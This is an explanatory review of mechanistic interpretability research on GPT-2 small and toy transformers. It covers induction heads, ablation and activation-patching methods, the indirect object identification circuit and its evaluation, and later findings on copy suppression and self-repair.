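# Small-circuit studies of GPT-2 small and toy transformers, 2022–2024: what they found and how well it generalized

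## Transformers, circuits and the experiments used to find them

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs by studying its internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tried it on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They studied one narrow task at a time, such as predicting which name finishes a sentence, predicting which year can follow 1517, or adding two numbers modulo a prime. Several of them worked on GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019, with about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To judge their results, readers need some understanding of what a transformer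 consists of and what the experiments can and cannot detect.

### Inside GPT-2 small

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation for a widely available copy of the model, lists a vocabulary of 50,257 entries and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. A space counts as part of the token that follows it, so "Hello" at the start of a text and " Hello" in the middle are different tokens. Tokenization matters because most of the experiments compare two prompts position by position. If a name splits into two tokens in only one prompt, the tokens after it no longer line up.

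The model produces one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry at every position. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Circuit studies often measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. A difference of 3 makes the right answer e³, or about 20, times as probable as the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged.

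At each token position, GPT-2 small keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position, then passes through twelve layers in order. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward block). Each head and MLP takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits.

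Elhage and colleagues treat the residual stream as a communication channel. A head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 2 added, unless a component in between has cancelled it. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can split it into contributions from the embedding, the 144 heads and the 12 MLPs. The split is slightly approximate because layer normalization also rescales the vector before each block and before the unembedding.

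Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. The work of a head falls into two separable parts. Its QK matrix (query and key) determines where the information comes from. For a position *i* and each position *j* up to and including *i*, it combines the two stream vectors into a single number, and softmax turns these numbers into attention weights A_ij that add up to 1. The OV matrix (output and value) determines what moves: it transforms the vector at each source position. Leaving the rescaling aside, the head then adds to position *i* the weighted sum

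Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

where x_j is the stream vector at position *j*. In GPT-2 small both matrices have a rank of at most 64 (768 divided by 12), so a single head can handle only a thin slice of the stream. The separation also has visible costs. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head in a one-layer model which makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Once the head attends to "keep", what it adds no longer depends on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

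An MLP processes each position separately. It expands the stream vector into a hidden layer four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit and projects the result back down. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues said they had much less success understanding them than attention heads. Their toy models have no MLPs, and the first large circuit published for GPT-2 small consists only of attention heads.

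### What counts as a circuit

One can draw a forward pass (a single run of the model from tokens to logits) as a graph whose nodes are the model's components, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds another's input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Because of the residual stream, edges join even distant layers, so there are many of them. The graph of GPT-2 small used in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) has about 32,000 edges.

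Researchers partly choose how to define the graph. A node may be a whole head, a head at one token position, the query, key or value of a head, or a single neuron, so two researchers who choose differently can report circuits of different sizes for the same behaviour. In an older usage, from work by Olah and colleagues in 2020, the nodes are features rather than components. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents something.

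Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off every node outside it and checking whether the circuit still does the task. Wang and colleagues based three formal criteria on this idea: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit before late 2022 needs only two attention heads. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer transformers without MLPs. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the circuit raises the logit of B when A appears again. For example, if the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley" and has already appeared in the text, the circuit raises the logit of "ley" after the next "Durs".

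1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "ley" it adds to the stream the information that the preceding token was "Durs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the last position from the current token, "Durs". It computes its keys from what the previous-token head added at each position, so the best match is the position of "ley".
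3. The OV matrix of the induction head copies the token at that position, and the logit of "ley" goes up.

Induction heads depend on keys that carry information about the previous token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output feeds into another head's keys; heads can also compose through queries and values. A one-layer model has no earlier head to compose with, and the researchers found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. Because the rule holds for any tokens A and B, they could test it on random tokens repeated three times, where the statistics of English don't help with prediction, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

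In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined an induction head as any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the logit of that token (copying). They also hypothesized that such heads account for most in-context learning, by which they meant that models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short phase early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply during the same phase. Ablating the heads in small models reduced in-context learning. For large models, they acknowledged that their evidence was correlational.

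Ablations in larger models have since supported part of the hypothesis. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing every induction head from models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that were predicting artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the two smaller models and dropped severely in the largest, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. The experiment tested only one synthetic task, so it doesn't cover most in-context learning. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads arise in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that training a modified transformer on a minimal task stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and observed that three of these dimensions account for the appearance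 of an induction head.

### Switching a component off

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and measuring how far performance falls. The choice of replacement affects the result.

Zero ablation, which Olsson and colleagues used, replaces a component's output with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and if a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, later components may depend on that vector as a constant. Deleting it then disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so what it deletes depends on the set. Their task used sentences in which one of two names occurs twice, but they took the averages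 over sentences with three different names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, because that is true of all of them.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer this to replacing the output with zeros or an average, which they argue, following Chan and colleagues (2022), pushes the model too far from the internal states it can reach. A resampled activation is at least one that the component produces on some input.

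### Activation patching in both directions

Resample ablation is one half of a more general experiment called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it by asking where a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" processes the landmark. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". A full experiment repeats this for every component of interest.

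The second prompt serves as a control, because a patching result always depends on how the two prompts differ. Both prompts are in English and both are about the location of a building, so components that deal only with those facts will not show up. If the second prompt were the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would find the components that handle language and miss those that handle the landmark.

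Researchers usually call the prompt on which the model does the task "clean" and the other "corrupted". Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising, which is the same as resample ablation) shows which are necessary to maintain it. The two methods can pick out different activations, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two heads, A and B, contribute to a model's answer, and the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The AND version of the model needs both heads to give the right answer, while either head is enough in the OR version.

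| Experiment (all numbers invented) | Logit difference, AND model | Logit difference, OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, no patch | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted run, no patch | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising: clean A in the corrupted run | 0 | 4 |
| Noising: corrupted A in the clean run | 0 | 4 |
| Denoising A and B together | 4 | 4 |
| Noising A and B together | 0 | 0 |

A researcher would wrongly conclude that neither head matters if they denoised one head at a time in the AND model or noised one head at a time in the OR model.

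Both patterns occur in real transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda's example of AND is a later head that depends on an earlier one, and their example of OR is the backup heads that take over when an ablation removes the usual ones. This self-repair makes ablated components look less important than they are, though it seems to be incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the ablation showed about 30 per cent of the original component's true effect.

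Denoising can also hide the earlier steps in a circuit. Restoring a late component restores whatever flowed into it, so patching that component alone may bring back the whole behaviour. In a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", Heimersheim and Nanda show that denoising identifies only the final neuron, while noising also identifies the head that carries "Nobel" forward to it.

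### Path patching

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so the experiment cannot show whether the head acts on the output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate these direct and indirect effects. They choose a sender head and a receiver, which may be the query, key or value input of another head or the final state of the residual stream.

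1. They run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, and save all activations from both runs.
2. They run the original prompt again, with the sender set to its value from the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, and record what the receiver would now compute.
3. They run the original prompt a last time, with only the receiver set to the recorded value and everything after it free to change, and measure the logit difference.

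Freezing the other heads in the second step prevents the sender from influencing the receiver through them. The procedure recomputes the MLPs, however, so a "direct" effect includes routes through an MLP. Researchers can trace a circuit backwards from the logits by repeating the experiment for each possible sender, then treating the important senders as receivers in turn.

### The logit lens

Unlike patching, the logit lens observes a computation without intervening in it. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist proposed the method, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing these scores across layers shows how a prediction develops.

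Because the stream is a sum, the same step works on the output of a single head. Wang and colleagues take the dot product of a head's output with the unembedding vector of a name. A large positive value means that the head pushes the model directly towards that name. The method takes little compute and requires no second prompt, but it misses any effect a component has through later components. For example, it misses the main contribution of the previous-token head in the induction circuit, which is to change the keys of another head. Wang and colleagues also note that the final layer normalization leaves these dot products on the wrong scale, although their attempts to correct for it gave similar results.

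### The studies in order

The studies resemble one another in style more than they build on one another. The Othello-GPT preprint, for instance, appeared slightly before the paper on indirect objects.

- December 2021: Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads in two-layer transformers.
- March 2022: Olsson and colleagues connect induction heads with in-context learning in models of many sizes.
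- 2022: Nanda and Lieberum post a first analysis of grokking, the sudden jump to good test performance long after a network has fitted its training data.
- October 2022: the Othello-GPT preprint examines how a transformer trained on Othello moves represents the board.
- November 2022: Wang and colleagues publish the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small.
- 2023: Nanda and colleagues publish the full study of modular addition, Heimersheim and Janiak the docstring circuit, and Hanna, Liu and Variengien the greater-than circuit. In the same year Conmy and colleagues automate part of the search.
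- April 2024: Heimersheim and Nanda collect the practical lessons of patching in their guide.

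## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Redwood Research, tried to explain how it picks the right name. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The sentences are ordinary English, but the model can solve them by choosing the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. This simple rule gave the researchers something definite to look for inside the model.

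Wang and colleagues explain indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. They believed it was the largest attempt at the time to trace, from input to output, a behaviour that a language model had learned from ordinary text. Their abstract on the ICLR website gives the number of heads as 28, but the full paper lists 26.

### The prompts and the baseline

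Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". Each template has a BABA version, like this one, in which the giver's name comes first, and an ABBA version in which the recipient's name comes first. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects are common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, so a given position has the same grammatical role in every prompt from one template.

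The paper uses short labels for token positions. In the example, IO is Mary, S1 is the first John, S2 is the second John, and END is the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. S1+1 is the token after the first John, here "went".

Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored higher on 99.3 per cent of prompts, but its mean probability was only 49 per cent. Most of the remaining probability must go to words other than the two names, and the logit difference does not include those words.

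Later counts give similar error rates. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found 884 errors in 100,000 newly generated prompts. The blogger ronakrm, in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ran the model on every possible BABA prompt, about 9 million of them, and found errors in 1.348 per cent. The errors clustered on particular names. With Lisa as the giver and Katie as the recipient, the mean logit difference was 0.02, against 1.82 for Lisa with other recipients. An average over random names therefore does not show that the model has almost no preference between the two names in some pairs.

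The three-name prompts that Wang and colleagues used for ablation and path patching follow the same templates. For example, "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to" has two equally plausible recipients. For mean ablation, they averaged each head's output separately for each template. The same position can hold a verb in one template and a preposition in another, so averaging across templates would have removed information about grammar as well as names.

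### Name movers

One can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit does roughly this, but they discovered the steps in reverse order. They began with path patching from each head at END directly to the logits, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect.

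The logit difference fell sharply when the researchers patched attention heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0. These heads attend from END mainly to the indirect object, with an average attention weight of 0.59. The researchers guessed that the heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads. In one of two tests that supported this guess, a head's attention to a name over 500 prompts had a correlation above 0.81 with how far its output pushed the model towards that name.

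The other test used the heads' weights. The researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This simulates a head that attends only to the name. The head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that passed this check. All three name movers scored above 95 per cent, while an average head scored below 20 per cent.

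Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. Both heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Their copy score, calculated with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, was 98 per cent, against 12 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model to hedge, since confident mistakes produce a high training loss. Later studies examined other explanations.

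### S-inhibition heads and their two signals

Name movers copy whatever they attend to, so something must direct their attention to Mary instead of John. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the key at Mary's position was unlikely to hold much information about the task, because Mary appears early in the sentence. They therefore used path patching to look for heads that affect the name movers' queries at END, and found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

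Patching all four heads at once made the name movers attend more to the first John and less to Mary. The four heads are called S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the subject. They attend from END to S2, the second John, with an average weight of 0.51.

An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from John by passing on the repeated name itself (a token signal) or the place where that name first occurred (a position signal). Both signals point to John in the original prompt. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered prompts and copied the outputs of the four heads from those runs into the run on the original prompt. They combined three kinds of alteration:

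- They swapped the names in the opening clause, giving "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, but it first occurs where Mary used to be, so only the position signal is inverted.
- They made Mary the giver, which inverts both signals.
- They replaced the two names with random ones in the same positions, which keeps the position signal and leaves a token signal unrelated to Mary or John.

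The table gives the logit difference between Mary and John after each transfer.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| John (original) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary (inverted) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Two separate effects that add up account for these numbers fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted one. The formula's average error is 7 per cent of the baseline, and it gives the position signal more than twice the weight of the token signal. When both signals are inverted, the name movers attend to the first John and copy it, and the model favours the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

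The position signal seems to be relative. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from prompts with longer openings but the same distance between the two Johns, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. This suggested to them that the heads transmit something like the distance from S2 back to S1, but they could not fully explain either signal.

Later evidence suggests that the keys matter more than Wang and colleagues assumed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes circuits traced separately for each prompt the model answered correctly. These circuits clustered by prompt structure. In a BABA prompt, where the indirect object comes second, four heads mark its position with a feature the paper labels "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the name because of that mark. Most of the 2022 results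 were averaged over both name orders, so they cannot show this difference.

### Heads that detect the repeated name

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first John but attend to the second. Earlier heads must therefore have added this information to the residual stream at S2. Wang and colleagues patched the paths from every head at S2 into the values of the S-inhibition heads and found that four heads had a clear effect.

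Two of the four heads, 0.1 and 3.0, are duplicate token heads, which attend from the second John to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second John to "went", the token after the first John, as induction heads do. Induction heads need a previous-token head to supply their keys, so the researchers patched paths into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at "went". They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the preceding token.

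Normally an induction head would raise the logit of "went" after the second John. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction head's output as a pointer to the first John and as a sign that the name has occurred before. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is implemented.

To check whether the heads behave the same way outside the task, the researchers used sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended more to the previous token than any other heads did. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern and among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token. These results make it less likely that the researchers inferred the heads' roles from attention patterns that occur only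 in sentences about two names.

Another patching experiment tied the duplicate token and induction heads to the position signal. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on prompts with altered positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent of that reduction. The token signal may not need these heads, since the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, where the name itself appears.

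Patching the keys of the S-inhibition heads revealed three more heads with weaker and less regular attention patterns. The researchers classed 0.10 as a fuzzy duplicate token head and 5.8 and 5.9 as fuzzy induction heads, and suggested that they amplify the position signal. There is less evidence for these heads. Head 0.10 did not stand out on random tokens, although on web text it does attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affect these keys, but in a direction that lowers the logit difference, which partly offsets their contribution through the values.

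Wang and colleagues list several checks they did not have time to run. They did not test whether the QK matrices of the duplicate token heads detect matching tokens, or whether their OV matrices copy position information. They also did not confirm the induction mechanism in the weights, as Elhage and colleagues had done for their two-layer models.

### Backup name movers

Most of the classes contained several heads with similar functions, so the researchers suspected that they had overlooked some. To check, they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail.

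"Interpretability in the Wild" repeated its first path patching experiment with the name movers removed and found that heads that had contributed slightly before became the main contributors. The negative name movers also worked against the right answer less than before, and head 10.7 even began to support it. Eight heads that belonged to no other class now had a direct effect of more than 2 per cent, a threshold the paper admits was arbitrary, and it named them backup name movers.

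Four of the eight backup name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble the regular name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to Mary and the first John and copy both, while 11.2 favours the first John. Head 9.7 attends to the second John and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Later work revisited the question.

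Because of this self-repair, the model performs almost as well without the three heads that have the strongest direct effect on the answer. The complete list of heads follows.

| Class | Heads | Attention pattern | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 to S1 | Add the position of S1 at S2 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 to S1 | Supply keys for the induction heads |
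| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 to S1+1 | Add the position of S1 at S2 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END to S2 | Reduce the name movers' attention to the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END to IO | Raise the logit of the name |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END to IO | Lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END to various names | Mostly replace the name movers after ablation |

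Each attention head belongs to the circuit only at the token position where its class is active. The circuit contains 1.1 per cent of the model's pairs of attention head and token position.

### Faithfulness and the smaller circuit

Wang and colleagues write F(C) for the mean logit difference of the circuit C after mean ablation of every head outside it, and F(M) for that of the full model M. Faithfulness depends on the gap

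|F(M) − F(C)|

and a small gap means a faithful circuit. The gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the performance.

A naive circuit with half as many heads was more faithful, with a gap of 0.1. It has 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each from the duplicate token, induction and previous-token classes. If faithfulness were the only criterion, the naive circuit would be preferable to the full one, and the researchers could have dropped the other 13 heads.

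Their other measurements suggest why the smaller circuit did so well. It leaves out the two negative name movers, which lower the logit difference. When the researchers removed only those two heads from the 26-head circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, well above the full model's. Leaving out heads that oppose the right answer can therefore offset leaving out heads that support it, so a circuit can nearly match the full model's logit difference while missing a large part of the computation.

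A circuit can also match the model on average while disagreeing with it on individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit separately on the prompts that the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong. Its faithfulness under mean ablation was 0.956, on a scale where a circuit with no components scores 0 and the full model scores 1. It agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the correct answers but reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the errors. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on most of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

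They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 head-position pairs raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on a separate test set, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced 17 to 41 per cent of the errors. The test set contained only 225 errors. The additions far outnumber the original 26 heads, so a circuit that also accounts for the errors is much less compact than one that accounts only for correct answers.

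Some of the newly reproduced errors depend on information that the 2022 account leaves out. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors and changed what the added heads retrieved from the object's position, as if the prompt had mentioned a snack instead of, say, a bone. The circuit then chose the right name in 107 cases. The object word evidently influences which name the circuit chooses, partly through the S-inhibition heads. In a separate experiment, changing only the name movers' keys at the indirect object's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, which is further evidence that these keys carry relevant information.

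### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues had already concluded from the backup heads that faithfulness was not enough to show that a circuit includes the whole mechanism. Their example is a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful but describes half of the mechanism. Removing that sub-circuit from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit fails while the model can still do the task.

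Their completeness criterion generalizes this test. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without K and M \ K is the model without K. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, too many to try, so the researchers sampled them in three ways. They drew random sets, removed one whole class at a time, and ran a greedy search that built up K head by head to make the score as large as possible.

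The 26-head circuit and the full model performed similarly after losing the same random set or whole class of heads. The naive circuit often lost far more of its performance than the full model did in these tests. The 13 additional heads in the larger circuit therefore account for some of the redundancy in the model.

The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The share of performance recovered is also 87 per cent, but this is a coincidence. For the worst sets, the circuit and the model differ by nearly as much as the whole effect the circuit is supposed to explain. The naive circuit had similarly high scores under this search, so the larger circuit showed no clear advantage on the hardest test. Something is missing from the published circuit, and it is largely unclear from the results what. One of the sets consists of heads 9.6,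 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, a mix of name movers, induction heads and a previous-token head.

Minimality guards against the opposite fault, a circuit padded with heads that do nothing. For every head v in the circuit there should be some set K of other heads such that

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. In words, removing v should make a difference once K is already gone. The set K is necessary because of redundancy: if three similar heads can stand in for v, the researchers have to remove them before the effect of v becomes visible. For 8.10, they first removed the other three S-inhibition heads. That left a logit difference of 1.01, and removing 8.10 as well reduced it to 0.24.

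Every head reached the threshold of 1 per cent of the full model's logit difference, some only narrowly. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, even with K chosen to bring out their effect. The criterion is also lenient because it requires only one suitable K and counts changes in either direction. Head 9.6 passed because removing it after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. This shows that the head has an influence in the circuit, but it is little evidence of whether the head plays the role the researchers assigned to it.

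### A test with misleading sentences

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening and the final clause, so that both names occurred twice before the prediction. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent.

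To test whether the extra sentence caused errors merely by making the prompt longer, the researchers instead added the same kind of sentence about the giver, so that John occurred three times and Mary once. The error rate dropped to 0.4 per cent. The errors therefore come from the second mention of Mary, as expected from the circuit.

The prediction succeeded, but it is not strong evidence for the details of the circuit. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, given enough effort. The rule "discard any repeated name" also only partly fits the result. Applied strictly, it would leave no name to output when both occur twice, yet the model still ranked the correct name higher on more than three quarters of these prompts. It must use some further information to tell the two names apart. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second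 Mary as well as the second John, a pattern that could not arise in the original prompts because they repeated only John.

### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running in every test of the 26-head circuit, so the heads never performed the task alone. Ablating a single MLP did little harm except in the first layer, where it reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating every MLP after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name received a higher logit than the correct one. The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, though no single one is, and the paper does not explain what they contribute. It also treats layer normalization as a background operation.

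The largest gap within the circuit itself is that the researchers could not explain how the S-inhibition heads find the second John, although they showed what the heads read there and how it affects the name movers. Path patching showed no significant direct effect of other heads on the S-inhibition heads' queries, and the fuzzy heads that affect their keys explain the attention only partly.

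## What later studies changed in the account of the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues did not know why two heads in the circuit work against the right answer, why other heads take over after an ablation, or exactly what the S-inhibition heads pass on about position. Later studies largely settled how the opposing heads work and made partial progress on the other two questions. Researchers also ran the circuit on prompts that its stated algorithm cannot solve and got an unexpected result.

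### Negative heads and copy suppression

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and found that it does this to other tokens as well as names. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. In the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, but not by enough to change the answer.

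The researchers checked both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. For the OV matrix, they simulated the head attending to each token in the vocabulary, one at a time. In 84.7 per cent of cases, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. For the QK matrix, they simulated a position where the model predicts a particular token, and in 95.7 per cent of cases the head's attention score was highest for that token.

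They then removed everything else from the head to see how much of its effect would remain. It could attend only to the 5 per cent of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower the logits of those tokens. The measure was

effect explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_ablated

where each D is the average KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) from the intact model's predictions. D_reduced is for the reduced head and D_ablated for mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the logits. The result was 76.9 per cent, and it rose to 88.1 per cent on the 1 per cent of predictions that depended most on the head. This is much broader evidence than the 2022 study had for any head, because it comes from ordinary text instead of one sentence type. It still doesn't explain when the head suppresses a token strongly and when only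 weakly.

Wang and colleagues speculated that negative heads help the model hedge. McDougall and colleagues found some support for this when removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from overconfident on balance to underconfident. They caution that the head's influence on confidence may be a side effect, and that the head may have formed to correct crude copying by earlier heads.

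### Backup heads and self-repair

Copy suppression also partly explains why ablating all three name movers hardly lowers the logit difference. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference changed after the ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total compensation. A good part of the self-repair therefore comes from weaker suppression and involves no replacement head.

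The backup name movers attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, and more when an ablation prevents the copying. The researchers tested whether this depends on the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". When they removed this direction from the input to the backup heads' queries, most of the heads barely changed. Some other part of the name movers' output must reduce the backup heads' attention, but the study did not identify it.

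Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair comes from dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, while late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top prediction lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together offset about 70 per cent of the drop in that logit.

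McGrath and colleagues show that self-repair can arise without dropout, and they conclude that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. However, they studied only one model, so they could not test whether dropout makes the effect stronger in GPT-2 small. Dropout may still affect how layers interact. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one added, even without ablation. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this pattern, and the researchers mention dropout as a possible reason, but the families also differ in many other ways.

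Both the indirect object prompts and the factual prompts are narrow sets. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed this self-repair when ablated. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

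Some of the compensation for an ablated head has a mundane cause, layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, so dividing by the smaller factor amplifies the remaining logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling contributes possibly 30 per cent, but they treat the number as only a rough indication. MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output also contribute, because they cancel less of it after the ablation.

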